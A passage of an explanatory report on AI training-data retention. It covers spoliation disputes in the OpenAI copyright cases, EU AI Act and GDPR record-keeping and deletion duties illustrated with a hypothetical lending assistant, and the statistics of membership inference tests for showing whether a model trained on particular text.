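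Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, reversed her ruling on February 6, 2026. He found that OpenAI had not disclosed any privileged material or changed its position on whether the legal advice was privileged, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). On the third ground, he distinguished denying an accusation of willful infringement from claiming good faith, in a part of the opinion reproduced by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. OpenAI had promised not to argue at trial that it believed its conduct was legal, so it could keep its lawyers' advice secret.

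This promise may prove expensive, because a successful good-faith defense can reduce damages to $200 per infringement, while willful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. The writers' current motion covers 194 works, so the maximum would be $29.1 million. A class of all affected authors would cover far more works.

Neither judge's ruling settled whether the deletion was spoliation. To prove that it was, the writers must first show that OpenAI had reason to expect a lawsuit in the summer of 2022. Their best evidence is probably the role of the outside litigation firm and the fact that OpenAI deleted no other training datasets. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) also alleges that employees knew at the time that the source was illegal. But nobody had sued yet, and companies consult lawyers about many risks that never become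 lawsuits. Attorney-client privilege covers ordinary legal advice, so OpenAI could claim the privilege without conceding that it expected a lawsuit.

The secrecy of the messages also matters to the last step of Rule 37(e), because an adverse inference depends on the reason for the deletion. Without the messages, the writers have to prove that reason with circumstantial evidence.

The Class Plaintiffs may not need the deleted datasets to prove copying. They told the court in September 2026 that OpenAI and Microsoft do not dispute having copied their works, and defend the copying as fair use. The deletion more likely harmed the plaintiffs' attempt to show the full scale of the copying. If so, a limited remedy might be to stop OpenAI from disputing a reasonable estimate of the number of books copied.

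ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes these rulings as a trap for developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, a California judge faulted the company for keeping pirated books in a permanent library, whereas Wang treated OpenAI's deletion of such books as possible evidence against it. The trap is real for a developer that already has pirated books, since either keeping or deleting them may hurt it. But a developer that expects a lawsuit can keep a sealed copy for use as evidence, which is very different from keeping a library for its engineers.

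### The order to keep ChatGPT's conversations

A second dispute is over ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' conversations. The publishers suing OpenAI, including *The New York Times*, want the logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduces news articles. A company that trains on its users' sessions, as Cursor does, would face with its training data the same conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy.

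The *Times* sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and wrote four weeks later to remind it to preserve its models' output. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to order this. OpenAI called the request disproportionate (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data*, 2025). On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Three days later she refused to reconsider.

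The order covered even conversations that users had deleted or had a legal right to have erased, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). In its brief against the order, OpenAI argued that users own their conversations and that the publishers were forcing it to override users' choices. In October 2025, the court approved a compromise that ended OpenAI's duty to save new data but required it to keep what it had already set aside.

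The two sides also fought over how many old conversations the publishers could examine. The publishers asked for 120 million and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then resisted handing over the full sample, telling the court in December 2025 that this would be one of the largest transfers of private information a federal court had ever ordered. In January 2026, Stein upheld the order to produce it.

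On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, along with virtually all logs from the service through which other companies use its models;
- continued deleting after the order of May 2025, including conversations already chosen for the sample;
- told the court that it couldn't search its logs or training data efficiently, although it had built tools for this and used them to look for the publishers' articles.

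The last allegation rests mainly on an OpenAI employee's April 2026 testimony, much of which is redacted in the public version of the motion. The News Plaintiffs also say that by June 2023 OpenAI already had a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million older logs and postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

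The steps of Rule 37(e) lead to different results for these allegations. The publishers complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs, for example, but compressed data is not lost if OpenAI can decompress it, as it did for the sample. The deleted conversations are lost unless the older logs can replace them. The News Plaintiffs argue that the older logs can't, because they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web while answering.

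OpenAI replaced just over a million of the sampled conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. These were roughly 9% of the sample, or 10% according to the motion. Even a small share can matter if the missing conversations differ from the rest, and the publishers say the replacements left too few conversations with web searches.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. The first request looks like an ordinary cure, but the second is close to an adverse inference. The drafters of Rule 37(e) warned judges not to use its milder branch to reach the results of the harsher one, which requires intent. So the publishers also argue that OpenAI acted with intent. Under *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a 2025 appeals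 court decision, they need to show only that this is more likely than not.

The publishers can also use Rule 37(b), which lets a judge punish disobedience of a court order. Under that rule, a judge can treat facts as established without finding intent to deprive, and courts in New York have applied it even to negligence. The publishers can rely on the order for a conversation OpenAI deleted on May 14, 2025, but must go through all the steps of Rule 37(e) for one it deleted on May 12.

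OpenAI responded to the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August 2026. It accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. It also argued that the publishers were presenting routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on the motion.

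The publishers can argue intent more strongly from what OpenAI told the court than from its deleting the conversations. Users had chosen to delete many of those conversations or had marked them as temporary, and protecting users' privacy is a plausible reason for honoring those choices. But if OpenAI knew it could search the logs and told the judge it couldn't, it deprived her of a way to protect both the users and the evidence. She could have ordered it to save only the conversations that contained the publishers' articles.

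Such a dispute is expensive even for the party that wins. By the time of the motion, the *Times* had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*), an amount that an applicant suing a lender could not afford.

English courts would start from a similar point. Under Practice Direction 31B, as soon as litigation is contemplated, lawyers must tell clients to preserve relevant documents, including electronic documents that a retention policy would otherwise delete. Where standard disclosure applies, each side must also reveal documents that harm its own case, even if the other side hasn't requested them. But England has no equivalent of the strict intent requirement in Rule 37(e), so judges have more freedom to decide what to infer from a careless loss.

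### The lending assistant's timeline

Suppose the lending assistant went live on March 2, so its 90th day was May 30, and the lender kept discarding chats every hour after that. The table shows how a federal court would probably treat the deletions at each stage if no other law required the lender to keep the chats.

| Date | Event | Deletion of chats |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 to May 30 | The assistant learns from 2,160 hours of chats, and nobody complains | Safe |
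| June 3 | An applicant emails that the assistant was "unfair" | Probably still safe |
| June 15 | Another applicant's lawyer threatens a discrimination suit and asks the lender to keep its chats | The duty to preserve begins |
| June 15 to June 29 | The legal department forgets to tell the engineers, who let the deletion run for another 336 hours | Curable, if the loss harms the applicant's case |
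| June 29 | The engineers start saving the chats | No further loss |
| July 10 | A manager reads the saved chats, sees that they look bad, and erases them | Sanctionable by adverse inference or default judgment |
| August 3 | The court orders the lender to preserve all new chats | From now on, even a careless deletion may be sanctionable under Rule 37(b) |

The duty could begin before June 15. If the lender's monitoring had shown the disparity in May and a staff member had warned of a discrimination claim, a court might decide that the lender foresaw a lawsuit from then on. A lender that never checks its assistant may therefore be free to delete data for longer, although its failure to check is evidence that it took too little care.

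The judge would first look for replacements for the chats lost in the two weeks of careless deletion. The nightly backups might contain up to 14 of the 336 hours of chats, and the loan officers' files should show which documents the assistant requested. If these weren't enough, the judge could bar the lender from claiming that the missing chats contained innocent reasons for the requests.

If a backup still has the chats the manager deleted on July 10, they aren't lost, and Rule 37(e) doesn't apply even though the manager tried to destroy evidence. The court would have to rely on other powers to punish the attempt, such as its inherent authority over bad-faith conduct.

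The applicant's biggest problem is that the chats from March to May, which could have been the best evidence of how the assistant learned to treat her group differently, were all gone before the lender's duty to keep data began on June 15. Rule 37(e) gives her no remedy for that loss, but it does protect whatever the lender still had on that date, including the nightly checkpoints, reward code, training logs and staff messages. If the lender's software overwrites old checkpoints to save space, the lender has to turn that off.

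## What regulators require developers to document, keep and delete

The applicant who sues the lender would be better off if a regulation had required the lender to keep its training data from the start. Suppose the lender operates in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers to describe their training data, and some must keep the description for ten years, but none of the Act's main provisions on training data expressly requires them to keep the data itself. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, often requires them to delete it.

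### Which rules apply, and from when

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. The Act calls the developer of either one the "provider", even if the developer is a company that uses the system itself under its own name. The lending assistant recommends whether to approve loans, so it is very probably high-risk, and the lender is its provider.

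The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments, changed many of the Act's dates in 2026. It has been in force since July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

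A system that reaches the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that changes every hour. The lender could argue that hourly learning was always part of the design, so no single update modifies the system. A regulator could answer that if the assistant has come to treat a minority differently, it is no longer the system the lender launched. The lender can avoid this dispute only by following the high-risk rules whether or not the exemption applies.

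### What the provider of a high-risk system must write down

*Article 10* of the amended Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its training data properly. This includes addressing the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, the cleaning and labelling, and any gaps. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The lending assistant fits this description because its replies shape the chats it is later trained on.

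Article 10 applies "whenever such data sets are used", and the lender would have only a weak argument that this excludes it because it has a stream and not a data set. The same article exempts systems from the rules on training data only if their development involves no model training. The words about outputs influencing inputs would also have little point if the article didn't cover learning from live use.

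The lender can examine its chats and then delete them, since Article 10 doesn't require it to keep them afterwards. But an hour is too short for a useful examination. If the lender trains on 850 chats a day, about 35 arrive each hour, and perhaps three or four of those come from a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, which is too few for any test to find a bias. To comply, the lender would have to keep something for longer than an hour, even if only running totals.

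The results go into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include:

- datasheets on the training data, with its provenance, scope and main characteristics, and the methods of selecting, labelling and cleaning it;
- planned changes to the system, and the changes the provider actually made over its lifetime;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for;
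- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

*Article 18*, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system enters the market or goes into use. The provider must also keep its quality-management records, its declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors. The article does not list datasets among the records to be kept. Financial institutions keep the technical documentation with the records that financial services law already requires.

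A datasheet could satisfy Annex IV and still be of little use to the applicant. "Chats with loan applicants, March to May, account numbers removed" is accurate, but an auditor couldn't learn from it whether the lender used her chat or how often the assistant asked people like her for extra documents. The signed test reports are more promising, provided the lender tested for the right thing. It is still uncertain how detailed these documents must be, because the technical standards that would specify this are late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

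### A right to see data that no longer exists

The Commission's *Article 74* contains the strongest hint of a duty to keep the data. It gives market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, "full access" to the training, validation and testing data sets used to develop a high-risk system, as far as their work requires it. For the lender, the authority would normally be the national financial supervisor.

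If the lender has discarded its chats, the supervisor's right of access might cover only the data that still exists when the supervisor asks. Or it might imply a duty to keep the data, because otherwise any provider could defeat the right by deleting everything after training. The wording gives the second reading some support, because the right is to "full" access and covers data sets "used" in development, which is often over before a regulator asks for access.

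The first reading is still more likely to prevail. The EU legislature listed what providers must keep for ten years and left datasets off the list. An implied duty would also have no time limit, so the lender wouldn't know whether to store applicants' chats for one year or thirty. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR's limits on storage in place, apart from narrow exceptions. It would be odd to infer an open-ended duty to store personal data from such a law. Regulators and courts are unlikely to face the question before the high-risk rules apply.

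Even on the first reading, deleting the data means the lender may have to hand over the software that controls its updates, including the code that defines a "completed application", earlier than if it had kept the data. A supervisor may demand a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. With no data to check, it will reach that point sooner.

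The lender also has to show that it followed Article 10. If it examined every batch for bias and kept the results, it can present those results as evidence. If it kept neither the chats nor the results, the supervisor can act on the missing documentation without proving that the chats were biased.

### General-purpose models

The company that made the assistant's underlying language model has different duties. Under the Commission's *Article 53*, it must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

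The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must cover: the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how they were obtained, selected and filtered, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources or biases. As with high-risk systems, the provider must describe the data to regulators.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that shows how long this description might be. In five answers, the provider describes how it obtained and processed the data, what the data contains, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. The recommended lengths add up to about 1,400 words, while the dataset may contain trillions of words. The provider also ticks boxes for sources such as web crawling and user data, and gives the Commission's AI Office the amount of data to two significant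 figures. A developer could complete the form without a stored dataset if its staff took good notes during training.

Some of the Code's smaller commitments would help an auditor more. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and protect them from unintended changes. The form also has a field for a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's file, for signatories who distribute the files and have one available. An auditor could use it to confirm that the weights they are testing are the ones the provider documented.

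Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may request any information beyond the form that it needs to assess compliance. This could include crawl lists or filtering settings, if the provider still has them. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, but a truthful statement that the data is gone does not fall into any of these categories. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, through remote access or the source code. This works equally well whether or not any training data survives. The procedural rules for these evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

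The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the market. But *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice". A developer that keeps poor records of its training data is therefore more likely to be questioned at first than fined.

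### The public summary of training content

The training-content summary is the only one of these documents that the public can read. Providers must publish it by the time a new general-purpose model enters the EU market, while models that were there before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the contents, which cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning:

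- **Size:** one of three ranges for each type of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Licensed data:** whether the provider has any, and of what type.
- **Web pages:** the crawlers' names, the dates of collection, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
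- **User data:** whether the provider trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other products, and which products.
- **Synthetic data:** which AI models produced it.

The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, but much of it is too coarse for that. The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, so the RedPajama dataset, with 1.2 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a dataset a thousandth of its size. Providers don't have to list individual works, so novelists can't find out whether a provider used their books. The AI Office won't check individual works either. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

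A provider that trains on users' chats must disclose this in the summary, even if it deletes the chats within the hour. This is the summary's most useful feature for models whose training data wasn't kept. But the summary doesn't show how many chats the provider used, what period they came from, or whether the provider still has them. The user-data section also leaves out customers' data that a provider uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

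The rules on continued training are lenient. The provider indicates whether the model keeps learning from new data, but may leave "dynamic datasets" out of its size estimate. If further training makes the summary outdated, the provider must revise it every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. A model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could go through nearly 900 updates in six months.

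The Commission is stricter about missing information for new models than for old ones. If a model was on the market before August 2025 and its provider can't find some of the information without disproportionate effort, or at all, the provider may say so and explain the gap. The notice makes no such general allowance for later models. A developer that trains on a data stream today therefore needs to record what the stream contains while the data is still available.

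### How good the first summaries were

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for published summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but weren't sure Microsoft intended it as the required summary.

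They divided the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, and scored each as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving important items more weight. The "transparency" score covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" covered how easily readers could obtain and understand the document.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
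|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document left out most of what the template requires about user data. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

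The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Blankvoort and colleagues say each overall score is the average of the template's section scores, but the published figures don't match. For example, SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, but its published overall score is 86%. One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scorers would be. The gap between Phi-4 and the others is too large for either problem to explain.

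A high grade also doesn't mean that a summary is true, since the evaluators graded the documents and didn't audit the datasets behind them. Bria AI scored 100% in most sections, but it reported using only licensed data and so had little to disclose. The assessment offers almost no evidence on how well developers describe training on user data. Four of the five developers apparently reported no such training, Microsoft omitted the section, and the companies most likely to train on users' conversations had not published summaries.

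### Why data protection law favors deletion

The AI Act leaves most developers free to keep their training data, but the GDPR restricts them if the data includes personal data. Article 5 allows an organization to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, a principle called storage limitation. The same article's accountability principle requires the organization to be able to demonstrate that it followed the rules. A lender that deletes every chat can easily comply with storage limitation but may struggle to demonstrate that it followed the rules.

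The conflict is smaller than it looks, because most of what the lender has to demonstrate concerns its procedures. To show that it respected refusals, it needs a list of the applicants who refused, the code that filtered them out and a count of the chats that went into training. It doesn't need the text of everyone's chats. It can also keep some chats to test the assistant for discrimination, if it defines that purpose in advance, tells applicants about it and sets an end date. It can't keep everything indefinitely in case of a future audit. The GDPR's preamble similarly states that an organization shouldn't keep personal data solely to be able to answer requests that people might make to see it.

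These rules would still apply to the chats if the names were removed, because someone who tells a lender about their job, street and debts is often identifiable without a name.

Article 17 also gives people the right to have their data erased if, for example, the organization no longer needs it or used it unlawfully. Exceptions cover data that the organization needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. The right may extend to a model's weights if someone could recover the person's data from them, so deleting the source chats may not be enough to comply.

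Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person require an organization to keep data it no longer needs, without otherwise using it, if the person needs the data for a legal claim. An applicant who suspects discrimination could use this right to save her chat. But the lender's deletion schedule makes the right almost useless to her, because she would have to ask within the hour, probably before she knew the lender's decision.

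To test for discrimination, the lender needs to know or guess applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for detecting and correcting bias, but the 2026 amendments widened that permission. According to Orrick, the use must be strictly necessary, and the developer must consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it in good time. The lender could therefore start with invented applicants who differ only in their names, and use real people's ethnicity only if that test was inconclusive.

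### Orders to delete data and models

European data protection regulators can order an organization to erase personal data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, covered models as well as data. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition, and it had to delete the resulting models and algorithms, along with the photos of customers who had closed their accounts. Private settlements can also require deletion, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded.

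To obey an order like Everalbum's, which required deleting every model trained on certain photos, a developer needs records of which models those were, including later ones that started from an earlier model's weights. A developer that erased its data without keeping those records might have to delete more models than necessary, or leave the regulator unsure that it had deleted enough.

Deletion orders can also harm people who weren't part of the case. If a regulator orders the lender's saved chats destroyed because the lender collected them without permission, an applicant with a discrimination claim loses her evidence. To avoid this, the regulator could have an independent custodian hold a sealed copy until related claims end, which would still stop the lender from using the chats. At a minimum, it could require an inventory before the deletion that lists the number of chats, their dates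 and the model versions trained on them.

### A retention schedule for the lending assistant

Suppose the assistant goes into use on March 2, 2028, after the high-risk rules take effect. The lender could meet its duties under both laws by keeping different records for different periods. The AI Act sets the ten-year period for the technical documentation. The other periods are reasonable choices that the lender would have to justify.

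| Record | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training copies of the chats | One hour after the chat, except for a random 2% | The software needs them only once |
| The random 2%, without names or account numbers | Six months after the chat | To look for bias that develops slowly |
| Chats that led to a recommendation to refuse | The time limit for challenging the decision has passed | To explain the refusal, and as evidence for the applicant |
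| Ethnicity data used in a bias test | The test is complete | Sensitive data needs the shortest period |
| List of applicants who refused training | The time limit for their claims has passed | To show that the lender left their chats out |
| Nightly checkpoints | The time limit for challenging that day's decisions has passed | To retest the assistant as it was |
| Reward code, filters and hourly counts of training chats | March 2, 2038 | They explain the updates and contain little or no personal data |
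| Datasheets, change records and signed test reports | March 2, 2038 | Article 18 of the AI Act |
| Anything relevant to an actual or expected lawsuit | The dispute is over | The duty to preserve evidence |

Chats that led a lender to refuse a loan belong in the loan files, separate from the training system. An applicant who doesn't want the lender to train on her chat may still want it to keep a record of why it turned her down.

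The 2% sample would contain 17 chats a day, or about 3,100 over six months. If a tenth came from the minority group, the lender would have about 310 to compare with the rest. Suppose the assistant asked 20% of other applicants for extra documents. A standard statistical test on the sample would detect the difference about 96% of the time if the assistant asked 30% of the minority group, but only about half the time if it asked 25%. A lender worried about smaller gaps would need a larger sample or a longer period, and could use this calculation to help justify either to a data protection regulator.

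## Testing the model for traces of particular material

The lender's training log can't prove that the lender left one applicant's chat out of the training data. If the applicant kept a copy, an auditor can test the assistant for signs that it was trained on the chat. Researchers call this membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied its basic form, in which the tester has one record and can query the model but can't look inside it.

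### How a membership test works

A language model assigns a probability p to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Its loss on a text of n tokens is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so a low loss is some evidence that a text was among them. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. A standard privacy notice will have a lower loss than a poem, whether or not the model trained on either. A better test compares the model with a reference model, ideally one that trained in the same way on everything except the text in question:

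score = reference model's loss − tested model's loss

The tester chooses a threshold and flags the text if its score is higher. A lower threshold catches more of the training data but also flags more texts that were never in it. Researchers therefore report both the true-positive rate, the share of training items flagged, and the false-positive rate, the share of other items flagged. A test can support an accusation only if its false-positive rate is low, and researchers often fix that rate at 1%.

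Suppose a test flags 5% of texts that were in the training data and 1% of texts that weren't. A flag then multiplies the prior odds by five. If the other evidence suggests a 20% chance that the lender used the applicant's chat, the odds are 1 to 4. A flag raises them to 5 to 4, or 56%, which is slightly more likely than not. If the other evidence suggests a 1% chance, a flag raises it to only about 5%.

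When an auditor searches widely, most of the texts a test flags will usually not have been in the training data. Suppose a test flags 5% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data, the test would flag about 5 of them and about 99 of the others.

A lender can't clear itself with such a test, because the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the material. It multiplies the odds that the material was used by 95/99, so a 20% suspicion falls to about 19%.

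### Why the false-positive rate is hard to know

This arithmetic depends on a false-positive rate that nobody can measure directly for a commercial model. The rate is the probability that the test would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without that text. To measure it, a tester would have to train many such models, which requires the rest of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, conclude that ordinary membership tests can't provide convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on a particular text.

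Testers usually run the test instead on other texts that were certainly not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example of how this can fail. In it, a model that never saw the disputed text has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on chance events in training. Its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A tester who flags any loss below 0.5 and checks the method on the other texts will measure a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

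The larger problem in practice is that the comparison texts differ from the disputed ones. Users of WikiMIA, a common benchmark for these tests, assumed that Wikipedia articles from before 2017 were in the training data and that articles from 2023 onward were not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, without using a language model. A membership test could therefore do well on this benchmark just by telling old articles from new.

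Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Pythia, a family of models whose training data and its order are public. They took a saved checkpoint and compared data used in training before it with data used after it. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the checkpoint had trained on them. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published tests told the two groups apart significantly better than guessing.

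A poor comparison can also make a test err in the other direction. Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the chance that a random training item scores higher than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned a model without certain book excerpts, so their test should have given about 0.5 for those excerpts, but it gave 0.257. When they replaced the comparison texts with unused ones from the same pool, the AUC rose to 0.523.

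Matching the texts for date and style still doesn't rule out indirect influence. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of her novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many web pages mention Harry Potter. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag data that closely resembles the training data but isn't part of it, and argue that a developer could discredit an auditor in court by demonstrating this.

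The lack of a dataset makes this testing harder, because an auditor can't confirm that a comparison text was absent from the training data. Reliably dated checkpoints are valuable here, since nothing written after a checkpoint can have influenced it. But streamed data arrives in chronological order, so an auditor should compare texts from just before a checkpoint with texts from just after it.

### What the best tests can detect

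Researchers can measure error rates properly when they train the models themselves. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a collection of web text. For each test they used 128 reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the tested model had trained on the usual amount of data for its size and seen it only once. Training on the data ten times raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights.

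*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real audit. The Allen Institute for AI had published the data, training order and checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last part of its pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens. The only change was that they inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and difficulty. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order without these insertions, so it served as a nearly perfect reference.

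One exposure to a new document made its tokens about 2% more likely on average, compared with its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false positive rate. A refined score that accounted for random variation within each document detected 8.8%.

Detection also depended on the type of text. With a separate threshold for each type, the simpler score caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The test caught more papers as repetition increased, from about 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

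The table shows what a flag from each of these tests would mean, if the false-positive rate really were 1%.

| Test | True positives | Starting from a 1% chance | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test without a reference model | 1.6% | 2% | 29% | 62% |
| Nearly perfect reference | 3.8% | 4% | 49% | 79% |
| The same, with the refined score | 8.8% | 8% | 69% | 90% |
| Nearly perfect reference, StackExchange posts | 52% | 34% | 93% | 98% |
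| Nearly perfect reference, papers seen eight times | 79% | 44% | 95% | 99% |

An auditor who doesn't have the model's training data can't train a close reference model, and is more likely to have an older checkpoint. When Banaei and colleagues used the checkpoint from before the 50 billion tokens as their reference, the detection rate fell from 16.5% to 2.8%, even with separate thresholds.

The trace of a document also fades as training continues. Documents from early in the run kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end. But the later training that turned the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect, so a developer can't count on ordinary fine-tuning to hide what a model learned in pretraining.

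A model may also do well on a text because it has learned from similar ones. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained models to predict which stocks would be most volatile. One model had never trained on data from 2020, the year of the COVID crash, but its predictions for 2020 had a correlation of 0.51 with the outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the model that had trained on that year. An auditor may be unable to tell two such models apart, so finding no trace of the data doesn't prove that the developer deleted it or never used it.

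### Testing a whole collection

A publisher with thousands of articles may not need to prove that a developer used any particular one. Pooling the articles averages out much of the variation that defeats a test on one document. In the OLMo experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221 on the scale of the loss, and the standard deviation of the differences was 0.0309. The ratio of the two, d, is about 0.72. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real use, the standard formula gives

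number of pairs ≈ (2.49 / d)² ≈ 12.1

so the tester needs 13 pairs. With the older checkpoint as the reference, d fell to 0.27 and the number rose to 87.

Either number is small for a publisher, but each article must be paired with a comparable text that the developer did not use. One proposal is to compare published articles with their unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that the published version is usually more polished and that other websites may have quoted it.

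Testing a larger collection of documents doesn't fix an unfair comparison. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted became about 4% more likely because the model had trained on other papers, which is a larger gain than a paper got from its own insertion. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unused papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

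### Getting the model to reproduce the text

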